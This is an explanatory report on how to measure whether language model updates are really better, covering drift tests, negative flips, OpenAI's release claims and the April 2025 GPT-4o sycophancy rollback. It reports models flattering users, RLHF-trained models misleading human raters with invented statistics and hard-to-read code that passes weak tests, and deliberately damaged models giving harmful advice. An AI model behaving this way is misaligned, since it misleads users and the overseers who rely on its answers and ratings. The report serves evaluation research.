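*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adapts the way laboratories check a scale. The tester weighs the same object twice, weighs an object of known weight, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan did the equivalent with two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase.

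The main test measures self-interest by offering a model more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs and checking whether it declines. It has 30 basic questions, each in six paraphrases, making 180 prompts. An automated judge sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the share in which the model declines. The unit of analysis is the basic question, because paraphrases of the same question are not independent evidence. Treating all 180 prompts as independent would understate the margin of error.

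For the null test, Kaplan ran every prompt twice on each of 40 model configurations. The two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance alone. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions would improve the test more than finding a better judge.

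Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors. A measured difference is significant if it reaches 1.96 standard errors, and the additional 0.84 gives a true change of 2.8 standard errors an 80 per cent chance of reaching that threshold. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A test like this could easily miss a loss of 4 points in a model that doesn't reason, and the result would be reported as no drift.

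To introduce a known change, Kaplan deliberately damaged copies of the models by training them on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data. The table compares each copy of Qwen with one trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in self-interest score, reasoning on | Change, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
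| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75 per cent harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same copy scored 30 points lower. On new medical questions, it gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 42 per cent without it.

Kaplan proposes that the training changed the model's inclinations and that reasoning before the answer overrides them. Measurements of the model's internal activity moved steadily with the harmful share, which supports the claim that the inclinations changed. The claim about reasoning is less certain, because replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also seemed to remove some of the drift from the answers. Part of the effect may come from having a reasoning phase at all, whatever the model writes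 in it.

Kaplan damaged these two small models on purpose, and a commercial update might never produce such a split. Still, the experiment shows that a precise test can miss a large change if its settings differ from users' settings. Developers change these settings, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5.2's thinking time. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

Kaplan also found that readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The comparisons with reasoning on used different servers for different copies, so changes of up to about 3 points in the middle column can't be distinguished from differences between servers.

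### Losses behind a higher average

A tester may know that a system changed and that its average score rose, but not whether the change helped everyone. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 questions, with these invented results.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

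On 1,000 questions, accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent because the update fixed 90 answers and broke 50. Each broken answer is a negative flip, a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5 per cent. Someone who relied on the old version's correct answers loses a slightly larger share, 50 out of 800 or one in sixteen.

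McNemar's test checks whether the gain could be luck. It ignores the 860 questions on which both versions were right or both were wrong, since these tell us nothing about which is better. If the versions were equally accurate overall, the 140 remaining questions should split about evenly, with 70 fixed and 70 broken. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from that:

(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4

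Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more less than once in a thousand. The gain in average accuracy on questions of this kind is therefore very probably real. Pairing makes the evidence much stronger. If each version had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions and scored the same 80 and 84 per cent, the equivalent statistic would be only about 5.4.

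But the statistic depends only on how unevenly the changed answers split between fixed and broken. An update that fixed 50 answers and broke 50 would have a statistic of zero, even though one answer in ten had changed between right and wrong. An update that fixed 190 and broke 150 would still pass the test, with a statistic of 4.7, and raise accuracy by the same 4 points while breaking three times as many answers. Reports therefore need to give the number of negative flips separately.

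Some of the 50 losses may also be noise. If both versions get a particular question right half the time, it will show up as a negative flip in a quarter of comparisons, even though nothing has changed. A null test gives a rough estimate of how many such cases to expect. If two runs of the old version differ on 40 questions, with one run right and the other wrong, around 20 will look like losses. To find out which losses are real, the tester can ask both versions each of the 50 questions many times. If the old version answers a question correctly 19 times out of 20 and the new version only once, the new version is clearly worse on that question.

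The medical exam results in the 2023 study suggest that losses like these happen in practice. GPT‑4's accuracy fell 4.2 points, from 86.6 to 82.4 per cent, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June version had corrected some old errors and made new ones. An unknown number of changes went from one wrong answer to another, so the published totals only show that the negative flip rate was between 4.2 and 8.2 per cent. On the visual puzzles, GPT‑4's overall score rose by about 2 per cent, yet the June version failed at least one puzzle that the March version had solved. In a July 2023 statement quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI acknowledged that most of its metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse.

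Fixed and broken answers can also differ in importance. If each broken answer costs a company twice as much as each fixed one saves, the 50 broken answers outweigh the 90 fixed ones. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose scoring a whole deployed system by the value of its correct results minus its costs. Those costs include the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the damage it does. They leave the worst failures, such as a severe clinical error, out of this sum and set a fixed limit on them instead, so that improvement elsewhere can't compensate for exceeding it.

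A developer can try to prevent negative flips during training by rewarding the new version for keeping the old version's correct answers. A new version that copied every old answer would also keep the old version's 200 mistakes, so the developer has to know which answers were correct. That is easy for multiple-choice questions and much harder for advice or essays. The method also covers only the questions the developer thought to include. Zou told Scientific American in 2023 that he and others were looking for ways to "surgically modify" a model's behaviour without unwanted effects elsewhere, and the magazine added that the best way to do this remained elusive.

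The alternative is to catch the losses after training. Abbas and colleagues recommend regression testing, which means that each time the system changes, testers re-run cases the old version handled correctly. This works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If the new version handles 1,000 independent cases without a severe error, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about three in every thousand requests.

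## What developers mean by a better response

A tester can count fixed and broken answers only by knowing which answers are right. Many of OpenAI's claims about its updates concern qualities with no right answer, such as a natural tone or fewer bullet points. A developer that calls new responses better may mean that they are more often correct, that they follow a written standard more closely, that people prefer them, or that they do users more good later on. One update can improve responses in one of these senses and make them worse in another.

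### Correct, compliant, preferred or beneficial

Correctness is the easiest of these to check. In the algebra problem from May 2026, for example, 4.37 solves the equation and 3 doesn't. For open questions, which have no answer key, testers compare the claims in a response with reliable sources.

Correctness can conflict with style. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but lower rates than the August model, GPT‑5.6 Luna. The results come from an addendum to the model's system card, the technical report that OpenAI publishes with each model. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, the average response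 became 12 per cent shorter and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even though OpenAI adjusts that score in favour of shorter responses. On a mental health test the score fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The new score has a standard error of about 1 point. If the old score's standard error is similar, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results on flattery, so readers cannot tell how much the update reduced it.

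Compliance is how closely responses follow a written standard, usually measured as the share of responses that break none of its rules. Suppose a teenager asks ChatGPT to play a romantic partner. Factual accuracy can't determine which reply is better, and the teenager may well prefer one that plays along, but the compliant reply is the one that follows OpenAI's rules for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, describes extra training to keep the model from engaging in such roleplay.

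Compliance and correctness also moved in opposite directions in the August update. GPT‑5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than GPT‑5.5 Instant, but did worse in long conversations about self-harm with a simulated user who tries to draw out harmful replies. The share of replies that followed OpenAI's policy fell from 96.7 to 90.1 per cent, so violations tripled. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant, but saw no increase in undesirable replies in its trials with real users and said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated conversations are deliberately hard and don't measure how often the model breaks the policy in practice. The trials with real users may have included too few conversations of this kind to reveal a change.

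Compliance scores also depend on the policy and the grader. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT‑5.3 Instant complied with the rules on hateful content in 90.4 per cent of test cases and GPT‑5.5 Instant in 82.7 per cent. In the August card, both scored 100 per cent. OpenAI warns that policies, graders and test questions change between cards, so scores generally can't be compared across cards.

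Preference is what people choose or rate highly, and developers measure it with user feedback and human raters. It is a good test for emojis, because removing them rarely changes the facts and readers can best judge whether they are annoying. Preference conflicts with correctness when people like a response partly because it agrees with them, as happened with GPT‑4o in April 2025, or because it arrives sooner. Expert reviewers don't entirely avoid this problem. Those who preferred o3-pro to o3 also rated it higher for accuracy, but an accuracy rating is only an impression unless the reviewer checks the facts.

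Benefit means what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether a student passes the exam or a patient sees a doctor in time. To measure it directly, a developer would have to randomly assign users to different versions and follow up with them weeks later. OpenAI's release notes from May 2025 to October 2026 report no such study of a model update. The October 2025 update for people in distress comes closest to claiming a benefit. Mental health experts guided it, and OpenAI wanted the model to calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services when appropriate. A user in distress might give such a reply a thumbs-down even if it made them safer.

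A more accurate model can still fail to benefit users. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, which covered GPT‑5.5 Instant, raised the possibility that people may trust a more accurate model more, even though it still makes mistakes. In an invented example, the old version gets 10 per cent of answers wrong, and a user catches half of the errors by checking. The new version gets only 6 per cent wrong, but the user checks so rarely that they miss nine errors in ten. The share of all answers that are wrong but believed rises from 5 to 5.4 per cent. Axios offered no evidence that this has happened, and an accuracy test couldn't detect it because it scores only the answers, not what people do with them.

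### Sorting OpenAI's claims

OpenAI announced eight updates to ChatGPT's everyday model between January and August 2026. The table sorts the main claims from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, *ChatGPT release notes* and launch posts.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Claims about facts | Claims about style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT‑5.2 Instant | None | More conversational, smoother, more natural |
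| 10 February | GPT‑5.2 Instant | None | More measured tone, key information first |
| 3 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant | More accurate | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT‑5.3 Instant | None | Less teaser-style phrasing |
| 5 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant | 52.5% and 37.3% fewer false claims on two test sets | Tighter, fewer emojis and follow-up questions |
| 28 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant | None | Easier to read, more natural, fewer bullet-heavy replies |
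| 24 June | GPT‑5.5 Instant | None | More tasteful and cohesive, less templated |
| 6 August | GPT‑5.6 Sol | 68% fewer responses with an error on one test set | More focused, less formatting |

OpenAI made claims about style for all eight updates, but about factual accuracy for only three. It gave figures for the accuracy claims in May and August and for none of the style claims. In March it said that tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks, and that GPT‑5.3 Instant directly reflected user feedback. "More natural" therefore most likely means that users prefer the responses, but without published ratings nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many users do, or by how much. In June OpenAI also promised that the model would follow complex instructions more reliably. Readers can test that claim by checking whether a reply meets every stated requirement, but OpenAI gave no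 figure for it either.

Some claims that seem to be about style also involve other senses of "better", such as accuracy. Removing a caveat makes a reply smoother, but it can also make the reply wrong for some readers. "You can deduct this expense" may be true for most taxpayers but false for those above an income limit. A grader that looks for false statements could pass that sentence despite the missing condition. OpenAI says it reduced *unnecessary* caveats, so the claim depends on who decides which caveats are necessary.

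The teaser phrases OpenAI cut in March included "You'll never believe…". Such phrases invite another message, so removing them may help users while lowering a measure based on how long people chat. Telling a teaser from a useful offer also takes judgement. In OpenAI's August example about the bike ride, the reply it calls stronger ends by offering to watch the forecast and asking "Want me to?"

Later announcements add speed and presentation to the list of improvements. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users, Adds New 'Intelligent UI'*, GPT‑6 Instant begins answering questions that need a web search 44 per cent sooner than GPT‑5.6 Instant. GPT‑6 can start its reply before it has finished reasoning, so an earlier start doesn't necessarily mean an earlier finish. The same update added charts, buttons and forms to replies, after several updates that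 had reduced formatting. Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 6 to all ChatGPT users with ‘Intelligent UI’* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT‑6 also finds supporting information more reliably. Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) describes the most recent update, a version of GPT‑6.2 Sol for everyday chat. Its advertised gains are in understanding images, following instructions and web research, all of which a tester could score without asking users what they like.

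Anthropic used a different baseline when it launched Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that the company compared the model with GPT‑6 Luna and claimed a lead on several tests. A comparison with a competitor helps people choose between products, but doesn't show whether existing Claude users will get better answers than before.

The two companies have also handled the conflict between brevity and quality differently. Anthropic limited the length of replies in Claude Code, then removed the limits after finding a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Luna, which gives shorter replies, and published its higher error rates the same day. Each choice could have been sensible for the company's own users, because a programmer may lose more from a small drop in quality than someone with a casual question.

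### How OpenAI counted errors in GPT‑5.5 Instant

OpenAI tested GPT‑5.5 Instant's accuracy on three sets of prompts. The primary set represents ordinary ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. Another set contains conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, and a third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checked the responses for errors. OpenAI calculated the percentage of claims that contained an error and the percentage of responses that contained at least one.

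The 52.5 per cent reduction is for the medical, legal and financial questions, and the 37.3 per cent reduction is for the flagged conversations. Both are relative, so a fall from 20 to 9.5 per cent of claims and a fall from 2 to 0.95 per cent would each be a 52.5 per cent reduction.

OpenAI probably ran GPT‑5.3 Instant again for this comparison. It says its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures at launch, but it doesn't specifically mention rerunning the accuracy tests. If it did run both models on the same prompts with the same grader, their scores come from the same measure and can be subtracted.

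The two ways of counting errors respond differently to the length of a reply. If the May figures come from the percentage of claims with an error, shorter replies would not automatically improve them. A model could even lower that percentage by adding easy, true statements. The percentage of responses with at least one error does tend to fall as replies get shorter. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

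1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, about 33 per cent of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one false claim, compared with 18 per cent of responses with 10. Halving the length of responses would therefore reduce the share containing a false claim by about 45 per cent without making the model more knowledgeable.

Changes in length probably don't explain OpenAI's gains, at least on health questions. GPT‑5.5 Instant's HealthBench responses were 11 per cent longer on average than GPT‑5.3 Instant's, even though OpenAI advertised tighter answers. GPT‑5.6 Sol's were 21 per cent shorter than GPT‑5.5 Instant's, but in the example above, a similar cut, from 20 claims to 16, would reduce the share of responses with an error by only about 17 per cent. OpenAI reported a 68 per cent reduction in August.

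Which result OpenAI chooses to advertise matters more. In May it found significant improvements on all three sets, but its launch post gave no figure for the primary set. In August it again advertised the result for medical, legal and financial questions, where errors fell by 62 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Luna, the new model for free users. On the other two sets, Luna's error rates fell by only about 30 per cent, according to OpenAI's system card. GPT‑5.6 Sol's error rates fell by about 60 per cent on all three sets. Someone using free ChatGPT for ordinary factual questions should therefore have expected about half the advertised gain. The Decoder points out that nobody has independently verified the August figures.

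### Testing on the old system's mistakes

The flagged conversations raise a separate problem, because OpenAI picked them for containing an error by an older model. Suppose an old and a new system are equally good, and each makes an error in 20 per cent of conversations, independently of the other. If a tester collects only conversations in which the old system erred, the old system's error rate there is 100 per cent and the new system's is still 20 per cent. The update appears to have cut errors by 80 per cent, although it improved nothing. If the tester had collected the new system's errors instead, the old system would have looked better by the same amount.

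Real systems tend to fail on the same difficult questions, which shrinks the effect. If both err at an overall rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the new system's error rate on the old one's failures is

p + ρ(1 − p)

With *p* at 20 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | New system's error rate on the old one's failures | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
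| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 8% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Running the old system again also helps, because it won't repeat every mistake, but it will usually repeat its own mistakes more often than another system makes them. If the correlation is 0.7 between two runs of the old system and 0.5 between the old system and the new one, the old system's second attempt is wrong in 76 per cent of the selected conversations and the new system is wrong in 60 per cent. The new system still appears to make 21 per cent fewer errors, even though the two systems are equally good.

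How much of the 37.3 per cent comes from this effect is unknown. OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "our prior models". If most came from models older than GPT‑5.3 Instant, the selection would favour GPT‑5.5 Instant less. The other results suggest that the effect was modest. A strong selection effect should make the gain on flagged conversations unusually large, but in May that gain was smaller than the gain on medical, legal and financial questions. In August each model's gain on flagged conversations was about the same as on the primary set. The sets differ in difficulty, so this comparison can't rule the effect out.

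To avoid favouring either system, a tester can choose the conversations without looking at whether either one got them right, such as by random sampling or by topic. Both systems then answer every question afresh, and the same grader marks the answers without knowing which system wrote them. A tester who wants past failures can collect equal numbers from users of the old and new versions during an A/B test. In the example with independent errors, if the tester uses the original replies, each system fails on all of its own half and 20 per cent of the other half, so both have an error rate of 60 per cent. Collecting equal numbers is fair only if users are equally likely to notice and flag both systems' errors. If the new version's mistakes sound more convincing, users will flag fewer of them.

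### How weights define "better"

During training, a developer has to combine different senses of "better" into a single score for each response. OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals or the formula that combines them. The simplest formula is a weighted sum, like the earlier one for completeness and brevity:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each *r* is the response's score on one signal, and each *w* is that signal's weight. Here is an invented example with two signals.

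| | Correctness | Popularity | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 70 |
| Response B | 70 | 80 | 73 | 75 |

Training makes responses like A more likely with the first pair of weights and responses like B more likely with the second. A and B have equal totals when correctness has a weight of 0.6, which makes one point of correctness worth one and a half points of popularity. More data could show more precisely how correct or popular each response is, but not how much popularity should make up for an error. The developer decides that by setting the weights, which define what counts as a better response.

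The stated weights can also mislead readers about what matters in practice. Suppose correctness has 70 per cent of the weight and popularity has 30, but the responses being compared all score between 88 and 92 for correctness and between 20 and 90 for popularity. Correctness can then change the total by at most 2.8 points, and popularity by as much as 21. Adding a signal also reduces the influence of the existing ones. OpenAI believes this happened to its main reward signal in the GPT‑4o update of April 2025.

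Developers rarely publish how much weight they give to a quality such as length, but OpenAI has done so for HealthBench. Longer responses have more chances to earn points from the benchmark's rubric, so OpenAI began reporting length-adjusted scores in the GPT‑5.5 Instant card. It deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for responses below that length. OpenAI estimated this rate by running several of its models at different verbosity levels.

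The length correction changes which model comes first. GPT‑5.2 Instant leads GPT‑5.5 Instant by 51.5 to 50.9 without it, but trails by 50.6 to 51.4 with it. OpenAI published both sets of scores, and in its main comparison GPT‑5.5 Instant beats GPT‑5.3 Instant either way. The correction is a reasonable defence against padding, but it also lowers the score of a response whose extra length is useful advice.

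Abbas and colleagues propose that developers set a fixed limit on a serious problem instead of giving it a weight. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. In August 2026 it released GPT‑5.6 Sol after the model had done significantly worse in the simulated conversations about self-harm, though the trials with users had given no cause for concern. The release did not necessarily break the promise, since OpenAI may have had good reason to trust the user trials more. But when OpenAI discussed the result, it did not say how large a drop would have stopped the release.

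## When people prefer a response that is not better

OpenAI made its promise about blocking launches after it released a GPT‑4o update that its trial users had liked. The update was worse than the model it replaced, even though OpenAI had asked people for their opinions during both training and testing.

### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For such updates, OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

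Before launch, the combined model generally got good results on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while, yet no evaluation in its launch process tracked it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work hadn't become part of the process either.

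The update had good test results, but OpenAI's testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and the company withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

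In its first account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the longer one, from 2 May, it is more cautious about causes, saying in what it calls an early assessment that the changes "may have played a part" when combined. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

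Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But according to the first account, thumbs ratings are a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, so perhaps only the separate reward signal was new.

### Approval as both teacher and examiner

Whatever the exact cause, OpenAI's new reward signal made responses that earn a thumbs-up more likely, and its A/B test then compared the versions partly by counting thumbs-up ratings. A good result showed that people liked the new responses, which is what the training had aimed for, but gave little evidence of whether the responses were good for them.

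Suppose a user's rating is the sum of a response's quality and how much it agrees with them. If an update lowers quality by 4 points and raises agreement by 10, ratings go up by 6. The reward signal registers this as an improvement during training, and the A/B test registers it again before launch. Adding more users to the test makes the figure of 6 more precise but doesn't reveal the loss of 4. (The numbers are invented, and real ratings are unlikely to add up this neatly.)

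To find the loss, OpenAI needed a measure that didn't depend on whether users liked the response. None of its offline evaluations covered sycophancy, which left only the expert testers' judgment. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. If testers often feel that a new version is slightly off, stopping every such launch would also hold back good updates, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' doubts turn out to be right.

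OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and give direct feedback. Their written comments can describe problems that a thumbs rating can't, although volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. In its first account, OpenAI had also said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This change comes closest to addressing the double use of approval, since advice that feels good on the day can look bad a month later. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and people may never find out that the advice was bad.

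Later models flattered less. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the ChatGPT website, harmful behaviours such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions were three times as common per turn in GPT‑4o as in GPT‑5, after weighting by strength. Helpful behaviours were only slightly more common in GPT‑5, which was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. OpenAI advertised a cut in flattery in October 2026 but has not published a comparison of this kind for it.

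### Why flattery gets good ratings

In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, participants rated sycophantic responses higher. An A/B test that relies on users to notice sycophancy and mark it down may therefore miss it.

The researchers first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of test questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had sided against the author of each post, but the models sided with the author in 51 per cent of them. The study tested a GPT‑4o snapshot from November 2024, so the April 2025 update could have worsened this tendency but not started it.

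Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT‑4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as justified in some conversations and as unjustified in the others.

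Participants who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three experiments. They were also 28, 21 and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they thought more highly of the replies. In the first and third experiments, which Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint, they rated response quality 9 per cent higher. They were also 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions, and they trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more.

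In the live chat, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic version 0.46 points higher than that of the critical version on a seven-point scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. Only about 400 people per version were needed to show a clear difference. Participants called the two versions "objective" or "fair" about equally often. People who mistake agreement for an impartial opinion will sincerely give it a high rating, so asking them to rate more carefully may not help.

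The main weakness is that the live chat compared the sycophantic model with one the researchers had told to treat participants' behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being flattered, and a balanced reply might have scored as well as the sycophantic one. The imagined conflicts had the Reddit verdict as a standard, but nobody had judged who was in the wrong in the real ones, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. All three experiments measured what people intended to do just after reading or chatting, not whether anybody later apologised.

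These limits make the 9 per cent figure a poor guide to what a developer would see when comparing two ordinary versions, one slightly more flattering than the other. But an A/B test that relies on ratings can detect sycophancy only if users rate sycophantic answers lower, and the experiments showed no sign that they do.

### Convincing wrong answers

Personal advice has no answer key, so someone can always argue that the users were right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses tasks that do have one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually first train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They then use its scores as the reward signal to train the language model.

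In one task, a small language model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one built from general preferences (votes on a public website) and one from people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. The researchers rewarded it when a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which imitated how the human raters check code. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

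Human raters then judged responses from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens to consult, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong responses approved, before and after | Rater error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
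| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second row, the raters did worse than a coin toss.

A short formula shows how approval can rise on its own. If a share *c* of responses is correct, and raters approve a share *t* of the correct ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is

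ct + (1 − c)f

Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and raters approve 80 per cent of the correct responses and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. They then approve 60 per cent of all responses. If the model learns to argue better for its wrong answers and raters approve 65 per cent of those, overall approval rises to 72.5 per cent, although the model is right no more often than before.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models persuaded people. The reading model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics and with arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the raters relied more on running a few tests of their own, and some of the faulty programs passed those tests.

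The experiment has serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not check it. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases it didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When the researchers re-ran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

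Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with general preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passage. This time accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids and that Wen's paper never mentions this choice.

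Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three cases, without human raters. The problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Still, the original figures are more useful as evidence of what happens when the reward depends on how convincing an answer sounds and nothing in training can check the answer. They are probably a poor estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

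Users often rate responses they can't check. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether two medicines are safe together usually doesn't know the answer, so they can only rate how convincing the reply is. Chandna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between users and annotators, the people a developer recruits to rate responses. A developer can give annotators sources and time to check the responses. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products.

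### Public votes

The general preferences in Wen's experiment came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read two anonymous responses and vote for one. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies use the rankings in their advertising. Hiding the models' names keeps brand loyalty out of the vote, but voters who spend a minute on two long responses will mostly judge what they can see at a glance. In a 2023 experiment summarised by Wen and colleagues, Singhal and colleagues trained a model on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and its responses became longer and worse.

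The rankings have another problem, unrelated to voters' taste. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on the site and published only the best result. As *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts, it also found that the site showed voters closed commercial models more often than open ones and removed fewer of the closed ones. The developers of closed models therefore collected more data on what the site's voters like.

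Testing many variants and picking the highest-rated one raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. If a company submits ten equally good variants and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points above the true level on average. A fresh round of votes on the winner would remove that advantage. But if the variants differ in style, the company will tend to pick the style that Arena voters like best, and the gain will persist in fresh votes. Only a different kind of test can show whether the gain extends beyond Arena.

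*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests that some of these problems built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large providers, and that the site's organisers can fix them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* goes further and concludes that such rankings measure how persuasive responses are to typical users. That conclusion depends on evidence about the voters, such as the experiments on flattery and length, because private testing and unequal sampling would distort a ranking even if every voter were an expert.

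### Too much of a good score

The size of the gap between approval and quality also depends on how hard a developer trains for approval. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this. The researchers needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised responses for the small models' scores, and then scored the results with the large model. The small models' score is the proxy, and the large model's score counts as true quality.

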